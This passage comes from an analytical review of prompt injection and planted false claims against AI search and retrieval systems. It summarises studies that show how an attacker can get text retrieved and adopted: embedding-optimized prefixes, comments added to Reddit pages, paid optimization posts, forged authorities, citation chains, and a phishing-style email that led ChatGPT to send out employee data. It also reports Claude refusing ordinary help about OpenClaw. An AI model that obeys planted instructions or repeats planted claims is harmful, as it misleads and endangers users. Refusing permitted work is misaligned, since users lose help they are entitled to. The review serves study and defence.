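Here the user is a reviewer who gives the paper to a model and asks for an assessment. If the model follows the authors' hidden instruction, the result misleads the reviewer and then the editors who rely on the review. The reviewer may also be at fault, since some conferences forbid reviewers to use AI. A Waseda University professor who co-wrote one of the papers defended the hidden text as a countermeasure against "lazy reviewers" who use AI. This defence is weak because the text tells the model to praise the paper. If the instruction works, the authors get a good review and nobody learns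 that the reviewer broke the rules.

For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Machine Learning set a better trap of this kind by hiding instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers. The instructions told any model that read a paper to include certain phrases, different for each paper, in its review. A review containing those phrases had almost certainly come from a model. The organisers rejected nearly 500 papers linked to reviewers who had agreed not to use AI for their reviews but used it anyway.

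The authors and the organisers used the same technique. As third parties, they wrote instructions that the model followed without the reviewer's knowledge. But the organisers' phrases contained no false claims about the paper's quality, so they did not misinform the review's readers. Calling something a prompt injection therefore describes how it works, but not whether it spreads a falsehood or is wrong to do.

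#### White text in a court filing

Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, points to the same trick in a US court filing, which contained white-on-white text. Website owners used to hide words this way to influence search engines.

Hidden text in a filing is a prompt injection only if it contains an instruction, and it has an effect only if someone gives the filing to a model. If a clerk asks an assistant for a summary and a hidden instruction makes the summary favour one side, the clerk, like the walker at the footbridge, has asked an honest question and received an answer that someone else arranged. Unlike the walker, the clerk knows who submitted the document, and the opposing side also receives a copy and has good reason to examine it closely. An injection in a filing is therefore riskier for its author than one on an anonymous website.

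### Does the line between instruction and persuasion survive?

All these cases depend on being able to recognise an instruction, which OpenAI's account of recent attacks puts in doubt. OpenAI says that early injections could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to include orders to AI agents, but that the most effective ones now resemble social engineering, in which a fraudster manipulates a person into giving up information or access.

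OpenAI describes an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a friendly follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. It lists several ordinary tasks and, among them, says that the recipient's assistant has full authorisation to retrieve an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about a process for new employees.

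A filter that looks for malicious commands will usually miss a message like this. OpenAI argues that catching it is the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The email doesn't show whether a company really has such a compliance system.

There is little evidence for OpenAI's broader claim. The company relies on its own experience and gives no count of attacks, and the 50% figure comes from one email and one request. Ye and colleagues' forged reasoning worked more through its style than its argument, so an attack that looks persuasive to a person can succeed for a reason that has little to do with persuasion.

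It can be hard to tell an instruction from a false claim. Imagine three versions of the stranger's page about the footbridge. The first orders assistants to report that the bridge is open, the second states that the council has asked all information services to list it as open, and the third simply states that it is open. The first is clearly an instruction and the third is clearly a claim. The second is a false statement about a request. An assistant might list the bridge as open because it is obeying the request, or because a request from the council would be good evidence that the bridge had reopened.

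One way to classify such a text is to ask whether the assistant's response would be right if everything the text states were true. If the third page were true, "open" would be the correct answer, and the same more or less holds for the second page. The first page states nothing about the bridge, so it could not justify the answer even if it were true. By this test the second page is a planted claim, even though it mentions a request.

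OpenAI's email is also mostly persuasion. If the assistant were really authorised to send the employee's details to a real compliance system, sending them could be reasonable. The user's broad request helped the attacker. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, whom Willison quotes, made a related point in October 2025, saying that adding ingredients to a shopping cart was generally a safer task for an agent than reviewing someone's emails and doing whatever the emails required. A false statement can do more to change what seems to be part of a task when the task is vague.

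A manipulated assistant has either obeyed someone it shouldn't have or believed something false. This distinction helps explain what went wrong, but it is much less useful for classifying texts, because an attacker can phrase an order as information.

False statements about authority are easier to guard against, though, than false statements about the world. A claim of authorisation in an email doesn't authorise an assistant to do anything, so the assistant can disregard all such claims without losing anything its user needs. It can't disregard statements about the footbridge, because it needs them to answer the walker's question.

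## How planted text reaches an answer through retrieval

An attacker, like the stranger who published the page about the footbridge, needs access only to something the assistant will read, not to the model, the developer or the user. Retrieval is therefore a separate part of the assistant's attack surface, which is the security term for all the points where an outsider can feed something into a system.

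However, getting an assistant to read planted text can be difficult. The text has to pass through five stages to reach an answer, and it can fail at any of them.

| Stage | What has to happen | What can stop planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The text appears on a page | Account checks, posting limits, moderators who delete it |
| Indexing | A search engine adds the page, or its altered version, to its index | The search engine misses the page, visits it late or drops it as old |
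| Retrieval | A search returns the page | Other pages match the query better |
| Selection | The system passes the relevant part of the page to the model | A reranker gives it a low score, or the system cuts it for length |
| Use in the answer | The model repeats the claim or follows the instruction | The model disregards it, or other text in the context outweighs it |

In the risk chain, the first three stages determine the chance of retrieval and the last two determine the chance of adoption.

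Poisoning a model's training data can also start with a false web page, but the attacker then has to wait for a company to collect the page, train a model on it and release the model. Any lasting effect is in the model's parameters, so it can influence answers without a search or a citation to the page, and deleting the page does not remove it. A page planted for retrieval can work as soon as a search engine has indexed it, but it affects only the answers for which an assistant retrieves it. Those answers often cite the page, so an investigator can start from the citation.

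### The objection that experiments skip the hard part

Many laboratory attacks begin at the last stage, with the planted text already in the context, so they test whether the model adopts the text but not whether the system would retrieve it. Zhang and colleagues point out that attacks on RAG systems, such as PoisonedRAG, generally assume the attacker can write to the database. In other experiments, the user asks about the latest email, which is the attacker's.

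In *Rag 'n Roll*, De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) made an early attempt to test retrieval and answering together. They built a question-answering program on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, and gave it a database of about 3,100 documents, 119 of which answered the test questions. The program answered 75% of the questions correctly. They then added one document for each question that gave a false answer to it, and correct answers fell to 43%. The program gave the false answer 19% of the time and both answers another 19%.

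Most attacks that used published techniques for raising a document's rank produced the false answer about 40% of the time, or 60% counting responses that contained both the false and the correct answer. A higher rank did not reliably lead to a false answer, and two plain false documents worked about as well as one optimized document. Changing the program's settings helped little, and the most protective combination severely damaged its ordinary performance. Adding correct documents on the same subject did make the attacks less effective.

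Chang, Bao and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, got a much starker result at the retrieval stage. They studied systems that use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If E(q) is the list for a question and E(D) the list for a document, their cosine similarity is

sim(q, D) = E(q) · E(D) / (|E(q)| |E(D)|)

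This score runs from −1 to 1. The system passes the K highest-scoring documents to the model, so planted text reaches the model only if it outscores the Kth-best legitimate document.

Chang and colleagues took 100 questions from each of 11 standard collections, which held between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, and set the number of documents retrieved per question (K) to 5. For each question they added a single document containing only a command to give a fixed answer, and the systems never retrieved it.

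They then wrote a program that searches for a few tokens to place before the command. The program only needs to send text to the embedding model and read the numbers it returns, so it works without access to the model's internals. With about ten added tokens, the systems retrieved the command for nearly every question in most collections. The search cost as little as 21 US cents per question.

Competition from legitimate documents affected the attack's success, but the size of the collection made no noticeable difference. Chang and colleagues measured competition as the similarity score of the fifth-best legitimate document. In a medical collection where this score averaged about 0.64, the attack never failed. In a collection of web passages, it averaged 0.75 for the questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed. Several highly relevant documents can therefore keep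 out even a planted document that the attacker has optimized.

On the web, this attack is limited because the attacker has to choose the question in advance and make a good guess at which embedding model the system uses. Rewording the question usually lowered the attack's success rate by less than ten percentage points. In a test on financial questions, OpenAI's embedding model retrieved text optimized for other companies' models at most 30% of the time. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that use a reranker or combine embeddings with keyword search.

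A model does not always follow a planted command that it retrieves. In one experiment, an email assistant built on GPT-4o retrieved on every attempt a command to give a fixed answer, but followed it in only 2% to 16% of attempts, depending on which text Chang and colleagues had added to get the command retrieved.

The two papers' results seem to conflict on whether a system will retrieve planted text that nobody has optimized. In *Rag 'n Roll*, plain false documents supplied an average of 1.9 of the six passages that the model read. The results probably differ because De Stefano and colleagues planted false answers, while Chang and colleagues planted commands. A false document about a subject resembles questions on that subject, but a bare command to answer "yes" resembles hardly any question.

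The objection is therefore strong against planted instructions on their own but much weaker against planted claims. An attacker can also put an instruction in a page that is relevant for other reasons, as the stranger did with the guide to local walks. But a system that splits pages into passages might retrieve the part about footpaths without the instruction.

### Adding text to a page that agents already read

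On the open web, an attacker competes with every other indexed page and cannot predict the queries that a search agent will write. Zhang and colleagues studied an attack that avoids both problems, in which the attacker finds a page that agents already retrieve and adds a comment to it.

Researchers gave 176 questions to three openly available research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which search Google and write reports with citations. The questions fell into 11 topics, such as cancelling a broadband contract, choosing antivirus software and finding Mexican food near Austin. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, and more than half of those were on Reddit.

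To measure how often a page comes back, Zhang and colleagues define its recurrence:

ρ(u; Q) = (1/|Q|) Σ 1[u ∈ R(q)]

A page's recurrence is the share of a set of related questions for which an agent retrieves that page. In the formula, Q is the set of questions, R(q) is the set of pages the agent retrieves for question q, and 1[u ∈ R(q)] equals 1 if page u is in R(q) and 0 if it isn't. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners, so that video has a recurrence of 1. A page with a recurrence of 1 may still rank low or go unused.

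Each agent retrieved at least one user-written page for two or more questions in at least 10 of the 11 topics. STORM repeatedly retrieved 48 such pages for the broadband contract. For weight-loss supplements, no agent repeatedly retrieved more than one, perhaps because health authorities' websites dominate the results. Some repetition was inevitable because the questions within a topic were rewordings of one, two or three originals. But people who want to cancel the same contract also ask much the same question in different words, so these questions are a fair model of the attacker's opportunity.

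#### Emulating the attack

Zhang and colleagues tested planted text in real searches without posting anything on the web. They placed a program between each agent and the search engine. When a search returned the chosen page, the program added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business to the short extract that the agent received. If the search did not return that page, the agent saw no planted text.

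The table shows the results of altering one page per topic. Exposure means that the agent received the altered text.

| Agent | Runs with exposure | Reports mentioning the invented name, all runs | Reports mentioning it, exposed runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract gives the range from the last column, 38% to 51%. Someone who asked one of these agents a question would have faced the lower rates in the middle column. No report mentioned an invented name unless the agent had been exposed to the altered text, so that text must have caused the mentions.

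Much of the difference between the agents comes from how they select retrieved text. Co-STORM stored every extract it received as evidence and cited the altered page in every exposed run. OmniThink passed on only the three passages most similar to the section it was writing, which filtered out some of the planted text. Altering three pages instead of one raised exposure to between 66% and 88%, and mentions across all runs to between 33% and 46%.

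Extracts are short, so 13 added words make up a large part of one. Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave the agents complete Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. The planted text was at most 4% of what was retrieved, but the agents still mentioned the invented name in 30% to 53% of exposed runs.

In exposed runs, the agents recommended an invented roadside assistance company 45% to 100% of the time, but an invented cryptocurrency at most 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may be more sceptical of an unknown currency. Each topic had few runs, so these figures are only rough.

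GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, wrote all the reports, and a newer model might use the planted text more or less often. Zhang and colleagues did not test commercial agents because that would have required publishing false text, which they considered unethical. They only counted those agents' citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 3 of the 748 from OpenAI's Deep Research. OpenAI's agent may be much harder to reach with planted text, although an agent can read pages it does not cite.

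#### The supplements forum

After an early version of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit forum about medical supplements said people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through the forum, and changed their moderation practices. Zhang and colleagues then adapted 460 questions from posts in similar communities, mostly about substances with little evidence behind them. They used the same emulation to measure how often Co-STORM would recommend a nonexistent compound.

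Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 of the 460 questions (21.5%) and mentioned the compound in 46 reports (10% of the total). It received the text much less often than in the main experiment, probably because the questions were more varied. When it did receive the text, it mentioned the compound 46% of the time, nearly as often as it had mentioned the invented names in the main experiment. An unknown supplement was evidently less likely to be left out than an unknown cryptocurrency had been.

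The moderators' account shows that people are attempting such attacks, but not how often the attacks work. The emulation also had no moderation, which might have removed the text before any agent read it.

#### Defences that Zhang and colleagues tried

Blocking eight large sites with user-written content prevents this attack on those sites, but an attacker could move to a forum that isn't blocked. Blocking the eight sites removed about two of the 12.5 pages that Co-STORM retrieved for an average question. The quality of its reports, which another model scored from 1 to 5, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26. Zhang and colleagues still say that blocking makes the reports worse, because the reports lose first-hand experience, which such scores measure poorly. That is plausible for restaurants and broadband contracts, but they did not measure it.

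Some filters discard text that a language model finds improbable, since optimized attack text is often gibberish. Here the planted sentences were more fluent than what real users wrote, so such a filter would have discarded genuine posts first. Comparing finished reports did not help either, because a report containing the invented name resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on the same topic resembled one another.

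Zhang and colleagues estimate that having another model inspect each user-written extract would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%. They did not test how many planted extracts this check would catch.

### Publishing on the live web

The emulation assumes that the attacker's comment stays online and that a search engine indexes it. Liu and colleagues tested both assumptions by posting invented material on real sites and later checking whether AI search platforms cited it.

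They began by finding out which sites the platforms cite. They put the same 120 questions to ten platforms and collected 17,211 citations of 6,356 sites. Twenty sites accounted for 70.8% of the citations from Baidu's assistant Wenxin, while DeepSeek's top twenty accounted for only 20.5%. The platforms preferred very different sites, and some favoured their owner's. Wenxin cited Baidu's own sites about 14 times as often as the other platforms did.

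Ordinary users could publish on an average of eight of the ten sites that each AI platform cited most. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and post on 22 popular sites, and 15 had low or medium barriers to both. Others required proof of identity or an established following, and Reddit's communities were strict about deleting posts. The platform that chooses the citation and the site that accepts the post usually belong to different companies, so neither company controls the whole path from post to answer.

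#### An invented concept, opinion and product

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published articles about the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", a fictional method for improving spacecraft fuel tanks. The articles contained made-up names and figures as markers. Any marker that later appeared in an answer had almost certainly come from the articles. The researchers did the same for an invented keyboard and for a real question, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. For each topic, they published one article on each of nine sites that the platforms tended to cite.

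Eight of the ten platforms cited the articles about the invented concept within seven days. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen did not. The next table counts only answers from the day a platform first cited an article on the topic.

| Topic | Platforms that cited the articles | Answers citing them | Answers containing a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
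| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

These percentages leave out the days before the first citation and the platforms that never cited the articles. Across all three topics and the full week, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% contained a marker.

Answers often cited an article without showing any visible trace of it in their text. Perplexity cited the articles about the invented concept in 37% of the answers counted but never repeated a marker. A marker shows only that planted text reached the answer. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the answer endorsed the claim or whether anyone would believe it.

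#### Ten more topics

Three topics are too few to generalise from, so Liu and colleagues invented ten more, including a television show, a snack shop and a theme park. They published three posts about each on the sites that had worked best before, and queried all ten platforms daily for a week.

Nine of the ten topics produced citations and markers, with three to eight platforms citing the posts for each. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% contained a marker. The tenth topic, a scented storage box, failed, apparently because the platforms misread or rewrote its name and searched for something else. DeepSeek did not cite the posts on any topic. With only ten topics, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 60% to 98%, and it applies only to invented subjects of this kind.

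#### Where the text appears and how long it lasts

The choice of site mattered more than the number of articles. For each of five obscure travel destinations, Liu and colleagues put one article on a site that AI platforms often cited and a matching article on a site that they rarely or never cited. The often-cited site produced the first citation or marker for all five. When they then added articles to the other sites, the most successful one needed 20 before any platform picked one up, and a self-hosted blog with 40 was not cited within a week.

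If this holds more widely, the stranger's new web page about the footbridge may never reach the walker, while a comment on a popular local forum might. The comparison is too small to show how much the choice of site matters in general, because the destinations and pairs of sites varied together.

Liu and colleagues removed all 27 original articles after the eleventh day. Citations fell, but Doubao, an assistant from TikTok's owner ByteDance, still cited the deleted articles about the invented concept over the next four days. Stored copies or a slow index could explain this. Assistants may therefore keep using a planted comment for some time after a moderator removes it.

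#### The 14-dollar purchase

Liu and colleagues also paid a vendor of generative engine optimization (GEO) 14 dollars to promote an invented scientific imaging technique. GEO means writing and placing web content so that AI systems cite or repeat it, and much of it is honest marketing. The researchers posed as scientists who wanted more attention for a recent publication. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had published 13 posts on five sites, from accounts that had previously covered unrelated commercial subjects. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated invented details from it.

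The purchase shows that someone with no technical skill can pay a vendor to publish text that ends up in an assistant's answer. But it involved only one vendor, one topic and one assistant's answer, so it doesn't establish a success rate. The web also had nothing about the technique beforehand, so the vendor's posts had no competition.

### Contested and well-documented subjects

Neither study shows that planted text can replace a correct answer that many reliable pages support. Zhang and colleagues chose some well-covered subjects, such as antivirus software, but no pages could contradict the planted recommendations because the products were invented. They also counted an attack as successful if the report listed the invented name among real ones. Adding a fictional restaurant to a list of good restaurants is easier than getting an agent to report that a famous restaurant has closed.

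Liu and colleagues mostly chose subjects with little or no earlier coverage so that they could trace the planted text, and they excluded health, finance, politics and public safety for ethical reasons. Their question about junior programmers was the only one in the main experiment that people were already debating widely, and the articles planted for it had the weakest effect. Existing discussion may have crowded those articles out, but the topics also differed in the kind of question asked, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause. Liu and colleagues say they do not claim to manipulate arbitrary answers reliably.

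The laboratory results are consistent with this. Relevant documents kept planted ones out of Chang and colleagues' systems, and extra correct documents weakened the attacks in *Rag 'n Roll*. But these results do not show how well this protection works on the web, where an attacker can publish many pages and the correct ones may be badly written or out of date. In a political dispute, both sides may already have published thousands of pages, and neither study tested the effect of adding a few more.

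The footbridge falls somewhere between the invented subjects and the well-documented ones. Few pages discuss it, but one is the council's notice, whereas none of the invented products or concepts had an official page saying they did not exist.

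## False claims planted without instructions

Someone may be able to make an assistant repeat a false claim by publishing it on a web page, without giving the assistant any instructions. For example, a page might state that a closed footbridge has reopened. An assistant that retrieves the page and repeats the statement to a walker is doing its normal job of finding documents and answering from them.

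### Is a planted claim a prompt injection?

Under the definition adopted here, a planted claim is not a prompt injection, because the page contains no instruction. The model has relied on bad evidence, as a person reading the same page might. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, describing its attack as "related to, but distinct from" prompt injection. The hiking club's outdated page has the same effect as the stranger's page, so a definition based only on effects would also count honest mistakes as attacks.

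The argument for calling it prompt injection is that a third party has chosen what the assistant will say without the walker's knowledge. It makes no difference to the walker whether the stranger wrote an order or a false report. Some planted claims are also produced differently from ordinary evidence. In several laboratory attacks, researchers test each text on a language model and have it rewritten until the model gives the false answer. Such a text is a tool for controlling a model, even though it contains no command. But advertisers also test slogans on focus groups, and that doesn't make a successful slogan an order.

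The choice of name affects what developers test and what customers think they are buying. If a company tests its assistant only with hidden commands and announces that it resists prompt injection, customers may assume that it also resists pages containing false claims. If planted claims are called ordinary misinformation, they may be left to fact-checkers, even though an assistant's developer could do something about them. Hidden commands and planted claims also need different solutions, because an assistant can ignore a retrieved page's commands but has to rely on some of its claims. "Planted claim" is therefore the more useful name, since it indicates that someone meant to deceive without suggesting that the model obeyed anyone.

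### The two conditions for a successful planted claim

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) is the starting point for most later work on planted claims. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the database that a RAG system searches. For example, the question might be who runs OpenAI, and the false answer might be Tim Cook.

For M questions Q₁ to Q_M with false answers R₁ to R_M, the attacker looks for a set of texts Γ that maximises

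(1/M) Σ 1[LLM(Qᵢ; E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ]

D is the original database, and E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) is the set of k texts the system retrieves for question Qᵢ after the attacker adds Γ. The term in square brackets is 1 if the model gives the false answer and 0 if it doesn't, so the whole expression is the attack success rate.

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions from this. The retrieval condition requires the planted text to be among the k texts retrieved. The generation condition requires the planted text to lead the model to the false answer when it is the only text in the context. These conditions can conflict, because a text that closely matches a question may do nothing to support the false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build each planted text from two parts, one for each condition.

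They planted five texts for each of 100 questions in each of three databases, which held 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million genuine texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the false answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. The abstract gives a success rate of 90%.

Two other attacks showed that neither condition is enough alone. When the planted texts only repeated the question, the system retrieved all of them but gave the false answer at most 6% of the time. When Zou and colleagues optimized texts to force the false answer without regard to retrieval, the system retrieved none of them and gave the false answer at most 2% of the time.

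The 90% figure is less alarming given that the system retrieved five texts per question and the attacker had planted five. Nearly all the texts the model received were planted, so it had almost no evidence for the correct answer. When the system retrieved more than five texts, the results included more genuine ones and the attack succeeded less often. Against an agent that could search several times before answering, the attack succeeded 52% to 72% of the time. For a similar result in the footbridge example, the stranger would have to plant enough texts to keep the council's notice out of the context.

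Zou and colleagues also tried planting commands. On the first database, commands succeeded 62% of the time and false evidence 97%, but the system had retrieved fewer of the commands. On the second database, it retrieved nearly all the texts of both kinds, and the success rates were 93% for commands and 99% for false evidence. Once retrieved, planted commands evidently worked almost as well as false evidence on the models of that time.

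### One planted text among correct ones

An attacker may be able to add only one text, while the system also retrieves several correct ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed an attack called CorruptRAG for this situation. They argue that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones. CorruptRAG's single text asserts the false answer and describes the correct one as outdated, which may lead the model to discount the other documents.

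The CorruptRAG researchers considered directly commanding the model to ignore the other documents, but rejected this because existing defences can detect such commands. The text they used comes close to a command, since part of it tells the model how to treat the rest of the context. It still counts as a claim because the model's response would be right if everything in the text were true. If the correct answer really were out of date, the model should discount the documents that gave it.

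ToxicRAG plants a longer story that acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and attributes the new answer to several authorities. Lu and colleagues compared the attacks by planting one text per question, using three sets of questions and four small models. ToxicRAG succeeded for 61% to 91% of the questions, the stronger version of CorruptRAG for 55% to 77%, and PoisonedRAG for 22% to 46%. PoisonedRAG can therefore work when planted texts are not a majority of those retrieved, though much less reliably.

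These rates probably overstate the danger. For one set of questions, the database contained only 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones. Nearly half of the retrieved texts were planted, including some that Lu and colleagues had written for other questions. ToxicRAG's lowest rates, 61% to 63%, came from the one database where genuine passages greatly outnumbered planted ones (9,139 to 100). Each figure also comes from a single run, and the attacks may have been tested on different samples of questions, so small differences between them mean little.

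But the stronger version of CorruptRAG beat PoisonedRAG in all 12 combinations of questions and model, often by a wide margin. A text that explains why the correct answer is out of date seems to be more effective than one that merely contradicts it. This is a risk for questions about things that change. A page reporting that repairs to the footbridge finished early would make the council's closure notice look old without contradicting it, and an assistant has good reason to prefer newer information.

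### False evidence compared with hidden commands

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested planted claims on search agents built on 13 recent models. Their test system, SearchGEO, gives each agent 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The attacker wants the agent to recommend an invented product or service.

The agents chose their own search queries. A program between them and the search engine replaced either one or three of the roughly ten results with planted ones. Chen and colleagues therefore assumed that the attacker had already gotten content into the results, which real attackers often fail to do. Each model had one clean run and six attacked runs for each of the 44 questions, making 308 cases per model.

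| What the attacker planted | Results replaced | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to the agent, hidden in a page's code | 1 | 0.3% |
| False evidence, hidden in the same places | 1 | 2.4% |
| A false claim in the search extract but not on the page | 1 | 1.2% |
| A page with forged authority, such as a fake medical journal | 1 | 14.2% |
| Three pages of different kinds that agree | 3 | 24.8% |
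| A forged authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 3 | 37.2% |

An attack counted as successful if the agent recommended the product, even if it also advised the user to consult a professional. In the clean runs, no agent recommended any of the invented products, so the planted results must have caused the recommendations.

The first two rows allow a fair comparison of commands with evidence. They used the same visible page and hiding places, and only the hidden text changed, from an order to a statement in the third person. On Gemini 3 Flash, the order succeeded in 2.3% of cases and the statement in 18.2%. A model can apparently ignore orders from an untrusted source and still accept its claims. The first and last rows differ in too many ways for the same comparison, because the last attack used three pages instead of one and put its claims in plain view.

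That result depends heavily on one model, however. The percentages correspond to one case and eight cases out of 44. Those eight cases were more than half of hidden evidence's 14 successes across all the models, and neither version worked on eight of the 13 models. Planted commands can also succeed more often than 0.3% of the time. The ones tested were fairly simple, whereas Ye and colleagues got agents to obey web pages more than half the time by adding forged reasoning.

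Even so, the contrast with the 93% that planted commands achieved in PoisonedRAG is striking. The experiments are not directly comparable, since planted texts filled most of the context in one and supplied a single search result in the other. Chen and colleagues think that safety training teaches models to recognise and refuse explicit instructions, but that this doesn't help against forged evidence, which contains no instruction to refuse. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

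SearchGEO probably overstates how well planted claims would work in the footbridge case. As in the earlier retrieval experiments, the products were invented, so no official page denied that they existed. About 30% of the genuine results contained only a short extract, which may have made the planted ones look more thorough. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the planted pages, judged the answers and was one of the 13 models tested. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with all of GPT-5.4-mini's judgments in a sample of its own cases, and having Claude rewrite some of the planted pages barely changed GPT-5.4-mini's results. However, nobody repeated the whole evaluation with a different judge.

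### Why agreement between pages is persuasive

In a further experiment on Gemini 3 Flash, Chen and colleagues varied the number of planted results. The success rate was 39% with one page supporting the product, 55% with two distinct pages and 77% with three. Repeating a single institutional source two or three times made almost no difference. The position of the planted pages in the search results had no significant effect, but with about 44 cases per position, the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

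Adding distinct pages also added more varied detail about the product, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of apparent agreement from the effect of the extra supporting detail.

It makes sense to believe a claim more strongly when several sources support it, provided that they are independent. Suppose an assistant has read the council's notice and is 95% sure that the footbridge is closed. It then finds three pages reporting that the bridge is open. Each page is five times as likely to appear if the bridge is open as if it is closed. By Bayes' rule, the assistant should multiply the odds that the bridge is open by five for each independent page:

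odds of open to closed = (5/95) × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125/19

| Pages counted as independent | Odds, open to closed | Belief that the bridge is closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 19 | 95% |
| 1 | 5 : 19 | 79% |
| 2 | 25 : 19 | 43% |
| 3 | 125 : 19 | 13% |

If the assistant treats the pages as independent, it will be only 13% sure that the bridge is closed and will tell the walker that it is open. If it realises that all three repeat one source, it should count them once and remain 79% sure that the bridge is closed. If it knew that a stranger had written them all to deceive people, its confidence should not change, because the stranger would have published them whether the bridge was open or closed.

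Two extra pages therefore help the stranger a lot. An assistant could protect itself by always counting pages that agree as one source, but if three hikers had each crossed the bridge that morning and written about it, the assistant would still be 79% sure of the closure when it should be only 13% sure. To avoid both errors, it has to find out where the pages got their information, which the text may not reveal.

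Citations sometimes reveal that pages depend on one another. In the last attack in SearchGEO, the review cited the forged authority and the forum post cited both. A careful reader would give the review and the post little additional weight unless they contained evidence of their own. The models endorsed the product more often with this citation chain than when three pages agreed without citing one another (37.2% against 24.8%). The chain was less successful only on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the two attacks had equal success rates on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. The chain also contained a forged authority, so the citations may not explain the difference, but they clearly did not make most of the models more cautious.

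### Why some models resisted

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of question or attack. Across the six attacks, the success rate was 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash, 0.8% on GPT-5.4-mini and zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude may still be vulnerable, since a true success rate of about 1% could also produce zero successes in 264 attempts.

Chen and colleagues warn that cheaper models may give users less protection without their knowing. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller of the two Claude models, endorsed the planted product in 12.5% of cases. But size does not reliably predict vulnerability across companies. The success rate was 6.4% on the small GPT-5.4-nano and 21.2% on the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

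The resistant models resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet flagged the planted results as possibly coordinated and answered from the other results. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.36 times per case on average and seemed to rely on what it had learned in training, which would help little with recent events, such as a footbridge closing last week. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched most, 4.9 times per case, but still endorsed the product 9.1% of the time. More searching helps only if it brings in pages that the attacker doesn't control and the model gives them enough weight.

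A planted claim can also shift an answer without getting the full recommendation, and the success rate doesn't count these shifts. Chen and colleagues had a model score each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it had moved from a correct reference answer towards the attacker's goal. In 15% of the cases where the citation chain was counted as a failure, the score was at least 0.3 higher than in the clean run. Even Claude Sonnet's answers moved this far in eight of its 264 attack cases. Such an answer might describe the invented product as one reasonable option among several.

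### Warnings and excessive caution

Chen and colleagues also tried warning three of the more vulnerable models. Following OWASP's guidance, they told the agent to rank sources by quality, look for two or three independent sources and treat all retrieved text as potentially hostile. They separately ran the same models inside OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with nearly default settings. The table gives success rates across all six attacks.

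| Model | No defence | With the warning | Inside OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The warning reduced the success rate for all three but affected some attacks much more than others. On Gemini, hidden evidence stopped working, while the citation chain succeeded slightly more often (68.2%, up from 65.9%). Asking for two or three independent sources may not help much when the attacker has supplied three pages that appear independent.

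Forged authority worked less often on DeepSeek and MiniMax when they ran inside OpenClaw, but its success rate on Gemini rose from 27.3% to 59.1%. Chen and colleagues did not identify which part of the software caused these changes. Testing a model alone may therefore be a poor guide to the safety of a product built on it.

Another experiment showed that a model can fail in a different way even when attacks on it rarely succeed. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend "skills", add-ons that extend what an agent can do, for ten high-stakes tasks in OpenClaw. With clean search results, GPT answered all ten questions sensibly, while Claude gave no useful answers. In eight cases, Claude wrongly rejected OpenClaw itself or the possibility of using a skill.

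The results reversed when three planted pages agreed on an invented skill. Claude refused all ten times, while GPT recommended the skill every time and supplied the exact command to install it. The same GPT model had resisted more than 99% of the attacks in the main experiment. It may have resisted those by relying on its training, which might have been little help with a question about new software.

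Claude's refusals kept users from installing a fake skill, but they also denied users accurate help when there was no attack. The experiment was small, and Claude's false rejections seem specific to OpenClaw, since they did not recur in three questions about a rival agent or eight about ordinary developer tools. When the task was less risky, such as summarising flight prices instead of booking flights, Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw but still usually failed to give a useful answer.

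### When the planted evidence is data

A false claim can be planted without being stated. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) planted fabricated datasets, and AI research agents drew the false conclusions themselves.

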